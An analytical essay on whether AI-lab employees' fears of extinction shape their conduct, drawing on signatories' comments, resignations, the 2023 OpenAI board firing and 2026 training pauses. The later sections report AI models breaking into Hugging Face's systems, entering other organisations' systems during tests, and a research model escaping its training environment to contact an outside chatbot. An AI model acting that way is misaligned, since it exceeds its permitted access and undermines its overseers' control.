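Seventy of the 1,134 signers left public comments, which show more about what they believe than the statement does. About seven refer plainly to human survival, extinction or disempowerment. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to survive. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who works in operations at Anthropic, considers it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing" to build systems smarter than people before anyone knows how to control them. An anonymous Google employee doesn't want a world in which their children are wiped out.

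About a dozen others mention catastrophe or loss of control without saying that it would kill everyone. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AGI safety at Google, explains that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

More of the comments mention competition than extinction. About twenty refer to a race or to competitive pressure. Swante Scholz of Google worries that his company is contributing to a race that makes existential risks much more likely. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says safety teams already have to sprint every few months to deal with new risks, and will at some point need more time than they have.

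Many commenters were reacting to the speed of progress they had seen in their own jobs. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote his own code a year earlier and now gives Claude high-level instructions. Joseph says the models do more of his team's work every month, including designing experiments. He isn't sure where this will end, but thinks rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. These comments are useful evidence for the view that working with the models makes people worried, because the commenters describe what they saw and when, but they don't show how worried the commenters were before.

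Others signed with reservations. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks AI will most likely turn out well. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, warns that badly designed pacing could do more harm than good, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI worries about companies using regulation to protect themselves. One anonymous Meta employee thinks people have exaggerated the hacking abilities of the best models, but fears what ordinary ones could do to poorly protected hospitals.

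Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many signatories and that "they don't want a pause." That may be true of most of them, but a few comments go further. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, writes that he is afraid of every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nolan also reports Krueger's guess that many people signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

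The comments show that people who work for the same employer and signed the same sentence can worry about quite different things. But we can't conclude from them that a tenth of the signatories, let alone of the staff, fear extinction, because only 6% of the signatories commented and people with strong feelings are more likely to comment.

### Earlier departures and letters

Warnings like Coxon's began well before 2026. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. His complaint was about one company's behavior, and it was more specific than anything in Coxon's posts.

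The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, wrote that the risks of AI ranged from deeper inequality to human extinction. They asked companies to let staff criticize them over risks and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. About a hundred times as many people signed "Pacing the Frontier", which did not name extinction as a possibility.

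Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and that, when he thought about saving for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far. Adler blamed competition between labs more than OpenAI itself. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would face rivals who cut corners to catch up, which would push every lab to speed up.

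Several employees left AI companies within days of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, partly to write poetry, and warned that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. She feared that a company holding people's most private conversations would be tempted to use them to manipulate its users. Her objection doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible, though news stories often grouped her with Sharma as AI insiders sounding the alarm. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* also reported that most people at the companies remained confident they could steer the technology without serious damage.

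People who resign in protest often go on working in the industry. Leike left OpenAI but later signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an employee of Anthropic, so his resignation was not a rejection of building advanced AI. Three of the seven names on the "Right to Warn" letter, Neel Nanda, Daniel Ziegler and William Saunders, also appear on the 2026 list, one under Google and two under Anthropic, though they may belong to different people.

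### What keeps people quiet

For years, former OpenAI employees had a strong financial reason to say nothing. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them indefinitely from criticizing OpenAI or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused, even though he expected at the time that this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

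After the report, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. But the threat of losing shares could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never acted on it, which made their silence very hard to interpret. An outsider in 2023 who saw few former employees criticize OpenAI might have concluded that few had any criticisms.

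Unvested shares discourage resignation even if the company threatens nothing, because an employee who leaves early never receives them. If more shares vest every few months, employees always have a reason to wait a little longer, particularly before a company goes public. Believing that a catastrophe is possible does little to weaken this incentive. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will die, and that the shares will otherwise be worth $1 million, should still value them at about $900,000. Coxon therefore made a real sacrifice, although he had not yet earned what he gave up, whereas Kokotajlo was risking shares he already owned.

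Employees may also keep quiet in public to protect their influence. A researcher who hopes to persuade executives to delay a model has to stay on good terms with them, and a public attack could end that. This motive is hard to observe because someone who holds back for this reason looks much like someone who has no objection. Saunders's account of the promise he and others won at OpenAI suggests that private pressure sometimes works, so staying quiet in public can be reasonable.

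Although the wording of "Pacing the Frontier" was mild, 267 of its first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. By a rough count, about a third of the signatories at Google did so, compared with a fifth at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Google's staff may have been less sure how their managers would react. But people also have ordinary reasons to keep their names off a list that reporters will search, such as wanting to avoid online abuse.

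### The people who remain

Worried employees often leave OpenAI, according to leogao, and Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of those who had focused on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left. Departures like these can lower the average estimate of risk within a company. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 80 put it at 2%. The average is 7.6%, and it falls to 5.1% if half of the more worried group leaves.

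If those ten people join a rival that started with the same mix, the rival's average rises to 9.6%, and worried employees make up 11% of the first company and 27% of the second. Something like this may have happened between OpenAI and Anthropic, beginning with Anthropic's founders. That would help explain the contrast Coxon drew between the two companies, and perhaps why Anthropic had so many more signatories. It would also mean a visitor to Anthropic could mistake years of employees sorting themselves between companies for something Anthropic teaches its staff.

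Employees who hope to make AI safer also lose a way to influence the lab when they leave. Adler and Leike could speak more freely after leaving OpenAI, but they could no longer argue in its meetings.

A departure can also encourage the people who stay to speak. paddo reports that Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a "preference cascade", in which people admit to a view they held privately once they see that others hold it too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, similarly said he signed "Pacing the Frontier" to help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. An employee who thinks only five colleagues favor a slowdown may stay silent, but may act differently after seeing 533 on a list.

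In a preference cascade, public statements can change very quickly while beliefs stay the same. Hubinger and Marks had both signed in July, and Hubinger wrote of what "we really do earnestly believe", as if the belief were already familiar at work. The evidence that a departure changed anyone's mind is much weaker. During the wave of resignations in February, an OpenAI employee named Hieu Pham wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The word "finally" suggests a real change in his view, but he might have been responding to the latest models rather than to the people who had left.

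## What documents and testimony show about the 2023 OpenAI board crisis

Employees who resign can only object to how a lab behaves, but OpenAI's directors had the power to change it. In November 2023, four of them fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Much better evidence has come out since, and most of it points to a more mundane explanation than the one many people assumed, which was that the directors feared what OpenAI was building. If that fear had driven the firing, it would be the clearest case of apocalyptic belief changing what a lab did.

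OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive until the board replaced her with Emmett Shear late on Sunday. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Sutskever joined the calls for Altman's return. On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

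### The first week

The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) reported that the exact cause was still unclear. One leading theory was that it came from tension between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its new commercial power, which overlapped with a wider split between "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and "doomers", who fear it. This was a reasonable guess about the directors' motive, but people based it on the directors' known views and associations. Sutskever was known to worry about AGI, and Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

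Within the week, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two anonymous sources who said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a model that could do math only at the level of a grade-school student. Even that ability made researchers very optimistic about what the model might do later.

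Reuters dropped a causal claim when it revised its story. In an early version, carried by NDTV, it described the letter and the algorithm as "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman". In a later version, carried by The Jerusalem Post, it described them only as "a key development ahead of" the ouster. Both versions relied on the same two sources.

Reuters never saw the researchers' letter, and its sources didn't specify which dangers it raised. Even these sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances. In the early version of the Reuters story, one source said Murati had told employees about the letter. OpenAI replied that her message only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery* adds that a source told The Verge the board had never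 received such a letter.

Because the sources were anonymous, readers cannot check what they stood to gain. Anyone who wanted Altman back would have benefited if the directors looked panicky, while the impression that the directors had seen something terrible would have helped their supporters. Elon Musk's interest was more obvious. He had just started a competitor, xAI, when he publicly asked what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman (Mollman, 2023), and he sued OpenAI three months later.

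### What the directors and OpenAI said next

In March 2024, the New York Times reporter Mike Isaac (2024) posted that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing. His report is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the firing was a clash between a fearful faction and a fast-moving one, because Murati was responsible for releasing OpenAI's products.

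The same month, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the directors removed Altman because trust between him and the board had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' announcement had described their reasons accurately, but that they had acted hastily and without a full inquiry. The firm found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

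WilmerHale probably saw more documents than anyone else has, but the public has only OpenAI's summary of the firm's review. The new directors who commissioned the review were using it to decide whether to keep Altman. They also had an interest in assuring customers and investors that OpenAI's products had not caused the crisis.

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said the board could no longer believe what Altman told it, including about OpenAI's safety processes, and hadn't known in advance about the release of ChatGPT. Fortune (2024) notes that she and McCauley had just argued in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

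Both women had lost their seats, and many people blamed them for nearly destroying a successful company. Firing Altman for lying is easier to defend than firing him out of fear of an algorithm, so they had reason to stress his lack of candor afterward even if fear had motivated them. However, the directors gave lack of candor as their reason on the day of the firing, before they knew how badly the public would take it, which partly answers this suspicion.

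### The books

Two books published in 2025 added detail about the months before the firing. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from one of them, *The Optimist*, by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to the excerpt, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. This complaint was about both honesty and safety, so the early theories, which treated the two as alternatives, could not account for it.

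Karen Hao connected the distrust of Altman directly to AGI. Fortune (2025) cites her reporting that Murati told staff she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI, and that Sutskever didn't think Altman should have his "finger on the button". Both doubted Altman himself, and their doubts mattered because he might soon control AGI. They could have had these doubts without a recent breakthrough.

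Hao and Hagey had many sources, some of whom had been on the losing side of the fight. A book also needs scenes, which tempts an author to describe what people were thinking. Hagey wrote that Sutskever was "astounded" by the revolt and had expected employees to cheer. Sutskever, who hadn't spoken to her for the article, later testified that he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. But he confirmed her claim that he had been waiting for a moment when the board could replace Altman.

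### Sutskever's memo and deposition

That testimony comes from a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before a trial. Lawyers for Musk and for OpenAI questioned Sutskever on October 1, 2025. Much of the questioning was about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors in 2023.

In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He had already discussed this with the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked for screenshots. He sent the memo only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned about the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever testified that he had wanted the board to fire Altman. He also wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman.

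Sutskever had burned an effigy of a deceitful AGI at company retreats, but the examples discussed in the deposition are mostly about office politics. Altman allegedly told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would work, and allegedly retaliated in subtle ways against Murati after she gave him feedback. In one example that does concern safety, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a company lawyer thought GPT-4 Turbo had to go through OpenAI's internal safety board.

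The deposition also showed that some of the evidence was weak. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever hadn't spoken to the lawyer in question, and he conceded that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. Murati had heard from a colleague that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behavior, and Sutskever had repeated the claim. Asked why he hadn't checked such things, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

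Sutskever had reasons both to protect OpenAI and to criticize it. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value, and he guessed that the company was paying for his lawyers. But he now ran a rival, Safe Superintelligence, and the memo complained that Altman had undermined him personally. His admissions that he relied on secondhand claims are the most credible part of his testimony, because they weaken his own case for the firing.

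### Musk v. OpenAI

The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had broken a commitment to keep it a nonprofit. He wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust and the company's for-profit structure to be undone, according to Fortune (2026). After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on May 18 and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

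The verdict therefore does not settle why the board fired Altman. The jurors didn't have to decide whether he was honest, or even whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The case is useful for the history of the crisis because of the evidence it made public. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of depositions by Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, according to the technology newsletter Sources.

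Toner's testimony matched what she had said on the podcast. In a video that Fortune (2026) quotes, she said that the directors used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, the causes she listed included Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes and complaints from two of his senior managers.

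McCauley testified that Altman had falsely told another director that she wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Toner had recently co-written an article that implicitly criticized OpenAI. McCauley had also heard that other people at OpenAI were "copying" Altman's dishonesty, Piedmont Exedra reports.

Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever had made the same claim, but he could only repeat what Murati had told him, so her testimony is the firsthand account.

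The witnesses were under oath, and lawyers with opposing interests could question them, but those lawyers chose questions that served their own side. Musk's side wanted to show that Altman was a liar, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how it used the events of 2023 to attack his credibility. Musk's lawyer began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers wanted the directors to look amateurish and too close to Anthropic. They asked Sutskever where Toner and McCauley lived, how often they came to the office, and whom the Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei had married.

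Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" in the evidence. Witnesses were also recalling events from more than two years earlier, and Sutskever often said that he didn't remember. Reports of the same testimony can also differ. According to Slashdot, Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Both accounts could be true, and in either case Altman hadn't told her about the release.

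### Fear or distrust

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single event. A researcher lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for it. The method suits the board crisis because nobody can rerun November 2023 with less frightened directors or compare it with fifty similar firings. Some evidence is nearly essential to an explanation, so its absence counts heavily against that explanation. For example, a burglary suspect who was abroad that night is probably innocent. Other evidence is hard to explain any other way, such as the stolen watch in the suspect's drawer. Much of what investigators find is neither, and shifts the odds only a little.

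One explanation of the firing is that the directors feared an imminent danger, such as a breakthrough that Altman was about to exploit. Another is that they no longer believed what he told them. The two explanations make fairly different predictions.

| Evidence | If they feared an imminent danger | If they distrusted Altman | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement | A warning, or a vague excuse | A complaint about honesty | "Not consistently candid" |
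| Sutskever's memo | An account of dangerous research | Examples of deceit | Examples of deceit, at least one involving a safety review |
| When the wish to remove him began | Shortly before, after some discovery | Well before | Sutskever had considered it for at least a year |
| Why they acted in November | The research had reached a critical point | They finally had the votes, or enough examples | Sutskever was waiting for a board less friendly to Altman |
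| What they did next | Stop or lock down the research | Replace the chief executive | Two interim chief executives, and no known order to stop research |

The announcement is weak evidence, because frightened directors might have hidden their real reason to avoid causing panic. The timing is much harder to reconcile with a sudden scare. Sutskever testified that removing Altman hadn't been feasible until several directors left the board in quick succession. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a majority required five votes. Three departures left six members and reduced the majority to four. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had also talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman. If he had been considering it since 2022, a letter about Q* in November 2023 can't have given him the idea.

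Sutskever's memo was private, and he wrote it to persuade people who could act on it. If he had known of a discovery that threatened humanity, he would have had good reason to describe it there. Suppose distrust and fear of a breakthrough start out as equally likely explanations, and a memo like this would turn up 90% of the time if distrust was the cause but 15% of the time if fear was. The odds would then be six to one in favor of distrust, or a probability of about 86%. The 90% and 15% are invented, and someone who thinks a frightened Sutskever would have kept the science out of writing would choose a number higher than 15%.

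The directors had read Sutskever's memo, which relied on Murati, so several of their accounts partly repeat hers. Multiplying by six again for each director who told the same story would therefore be a mistake. Toner and McCauley's own experiences, such as learning about ChatGPT after its release, are more independent evidence.

Testimony that the directors had acted out of fear for humanity would have helped Musk's case. In 2023 he wanted to know what had scared Sutskever, and at the trial he presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath for hours, and the testimony that became public was about lying. The public has seen only parts of the depositions, so a frightening passage could still exist, but Musk's side would have had strong reason to use it at the trial.

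A third explanation is a struggle for power. Altman was trying to get Toner off the board, and Sutskever told him at least once that he supported removing her. Sutskever was also unhappy about Pachocki's growing role. On this account, people who were losing influence acted against Altman before he could act against them. Much of the same evidence also fits distrust, and the two explanations are hard to separate because being undermined by a colleague is a good reason to stop trusting him. A power struggle explains Murati's part less well, since she had been Altman's deputy and later worked for his return.

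### Why distrust matters more in an AI lab

Fear of a sudden breakthrough probably didn't cause the firing, but the directors' beliefs about AI may still have mattered. A board has more reason to remove a dishonest chief executive if it expects the company to build something extremely dangerous.

Suppose directors see a 10% chance that their chief executive will one day hide a serious safety problem from them. At an ordinary software company, a hidden problem might cost $1 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million. If firing him would cost $5 billion in lost staff and business, they should keep him. But suppose they think the hidden problem could be an AI escaping human control, and they value avoiding that at $1 trillion, a very low figure for the survival of humanity. The expected loss is then $100 billion, so they should fire him, even though the chance that he will hide a problem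 is still 10%.

Several witnesses linked their concerns about Altman or the board's oversight to AI safety. Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among those goals, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. McCauley, as Piedmont Exedra quotes her, described growing doubts about the board's oversight at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". They could have had these concerns without believing that disaster was close, as long as they expected the board to eventually need to rely on Altman's word about something much more dangerous than ChatGPT.

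WilmerHale's finding is compatible with this. The directors could have had no complaint about the safety of any existing product and still worried that they wouldn't hear about the next problem.

Still, the apocalyptic belief may not have been necessary for the firing, since boards with no views on AGI also fire chief executives who mislead them. Its influence is easier to see in what some directors were prepared to risk afterward. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent. He thought she had put it even more bluntly. A director who only wanted an honest chief executive would be unlikely to say this, but it makes sense for someone who thinks that the mission is to make AGI go well and that a badly run lab could make it go worse. The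 same weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI into Anthropic. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about this, but recalled that the others were much more supportive.

Sutskever, who had talked about bunkers, disagreed with Toner. He told the lawyers that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that it "definitely" would not have done so in November 2023. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed the employees' letter for a similar reason. She testified that she was afraid her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety. So at least one of the 700 people whose signatures brought Altman back was worried about the same dangers as the directors who had fired him.

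## How the belief affects decisions on training and release

Every few months, labs decide whether to release their latest model and whether to train a more powerful one. If the people in charge believe AI could kill everyone, some of those decisions should differ from those of a company that only wanted to make money. But ordinary companies also delay products, for example after a security breach or to please a regulator, so a delay is good evidence of the belief only if a company without it would probably have gone ahead.

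### The chatbot Anthropic didn't release

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but didn't offer it to the public until March 2023. Anthropic says it wanted more time for safety testing and feared that a release would set off a race between labs.

Most of the usual alternative explanations for Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in mid-2022 don't fit. Claude had caused no public incident, no American law on chatbots was close, and Anthropic was nowhere near selling shares to the public. In hindsight, Anthropic gave up the chance to be the company everyone associated with AI, but the sacrifice looked smaller at the time. Nobody knew how many people wanted a chatbot, and a small company might not have wanted to pay for the computers to serve them.

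The evidence modestly favors belief as the explanation, because a company that cared only about profit would have treated being first as a reason to release. But this account comes mainly from Anthropic and makes the company look good. A memo from summer 2022 setting out the reasoning would be much stronger evidence.

Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid starting a race. ChatGPT started one when it came out in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude within four months. The same fear of AI that had justified waiting now justified a release, because a lab without a product would have had less money for research and less influence over its competitors.

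### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI began to write down in advance what would make them stop. They would choose a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and test each new model for it. If a model had the ability before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop. Such a promise is useful because people make it before they know how much money keeping it will cost. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version included a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety measures.

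Several of these promises weakened as the models improved. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine AI companies, and Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

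The low grades aren't surprising, because the institute campaigns against superintelligence and its reviewers included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who are both very worried about advanced AI. The finding about promises depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in early 2026, it argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

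This is the race argument adopted as company policy. The company may sincerely believe it, but keeping the promises was also about to become expensive. Either a belief that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous or a wish to keep selling would lead a lab to delete the promise. Only the sincere lab has a reason to seek an agreement under which everyone stops, so the two should act differently afterward. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This is slight evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because the call commits it to nothing until other companies and countries accept it.

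### OpenAI's summer pause

Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development of a model that posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that level, and it slowed work on the model.

Eleven days later OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until researchers had more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Smaller-scale training and product work continued. According to Forlini,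 OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

OpenAI's explanations don't quite match. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", referring to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Sam Altman told TIME that the decision wasn't about one incident, and that OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment". But Axios reported that he had earlier said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's announcement gave both the breach and the findings about Astra as reasons for urgency, and said the company had immediately halted some research after the breach. Most likely the breach caused the first halt, and the evidence about Astra helped turn it into a longer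 slowdown.

Others suspected commercial motives for OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models. In the Chinese business article *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) noted that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a single quarter. Its revenue was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion. Some people online called the pause marketing, and others wondered whether labs would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has paused for safety, for marketing or because a run went badly.

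OpenAI's weak finances are a poor explanation for the pause. A company that is losing money and trailing its main competitor has more reason to hurry, and Altman said the pause would affect later releases. If the pause was marketing, it's unclear why a company preparing for a possible share offering would announce that its best models were misaligned. A failed training run is harder to dismiss as an explanation, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also tightened security across its research.

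The pause cost OpenAI money. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about a tenth of one percent of the company's operating loss that quarter. The new monitoring matters more because it uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and OpenAI must keep paying for it after the pause ends. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure.

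The evidence favors the breach and the written threshold as the immediate causes of OpenAI's pause. Anthropic's staff appear to be more worried about extinction than OpenAI's, so if that fear alone determined who paused, Anthropic should have paused first. But four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also got into other organizations' systems during tests, but the company blamed internet access it had accidentally given them.

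Employees' fears may still have influenced OpenAI's decision to pause, even if no executive shared them, because researchers might have quit otherwise. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more would have left without a pause. The company's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former head of mission alignment had all recently left.

### The September pause

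OpenAI had a stronger reason to stop in September. On September 20, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume only after checking its fixes and completing more tests. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

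This pause was plainly a response to an incident, but OpenAI's plans for the model suggest a deeper concern. TechSpot reports that the company won't resume training that model and will instead start a new run with better alignment. If OpenAI had been worried only about a hole in its network, it could have fixed the hole and carried on. Abandoning the run makes more sense if its researchers also distrusted what the model had learned. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how well the run had been going, because OpenAI would lose less by abandoning a disappointing model.

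At a staff meeting earlier that month, Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause by several labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Such a company gives up less by training more slowly, since it can use the freed computing power to serve customers.

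Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Delaying could be a large sacrifice, but a company with widening losses might have waited anyway, so the decision is weak evidence of how much he fears extinction.

The government gave both labs another reason to look careful. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June, US authorities took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. After that, a lab might hope to avoid government restrictions by showing restraint. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the Astra delay. Fear of regulation could have encouraged the slowdown in general, but the escape explains the date of the September pause much better.

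### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh.

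In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve AI, and slow frontier development when safety fell behind. He also explained why he works on something he considers so dangerous. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI, and rejects the idea that it is fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. With the right choices, he believes, people can make the risk "very small."

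For someone who thinks this way, a 25% chance of disaster is a reason to be careful, and a reason to stop only if care can't reduce the risk. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he doesn't say what evidence would convince the company, and its own leaders would judge that evidence.

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. If so, that is a reason to distrust Amodei's judgment on this point, but it doesn't prove him wrong. Competent engineering has made many dangerous technologies much safer, but engineers usually learned from accidents that people survived, and they may not have that chance with a superintelligence.

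### Anthropic's six weeks

In the same essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted to give staff time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

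If that is true, the delay is better evidence of belief than OpenAI's pauses, which followed incidents. The alignment half of the stated reason is more telling than the security half, which would make sense at any company. Model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and it would want to protect them from theft even if nobody there had ever worried about extinction.

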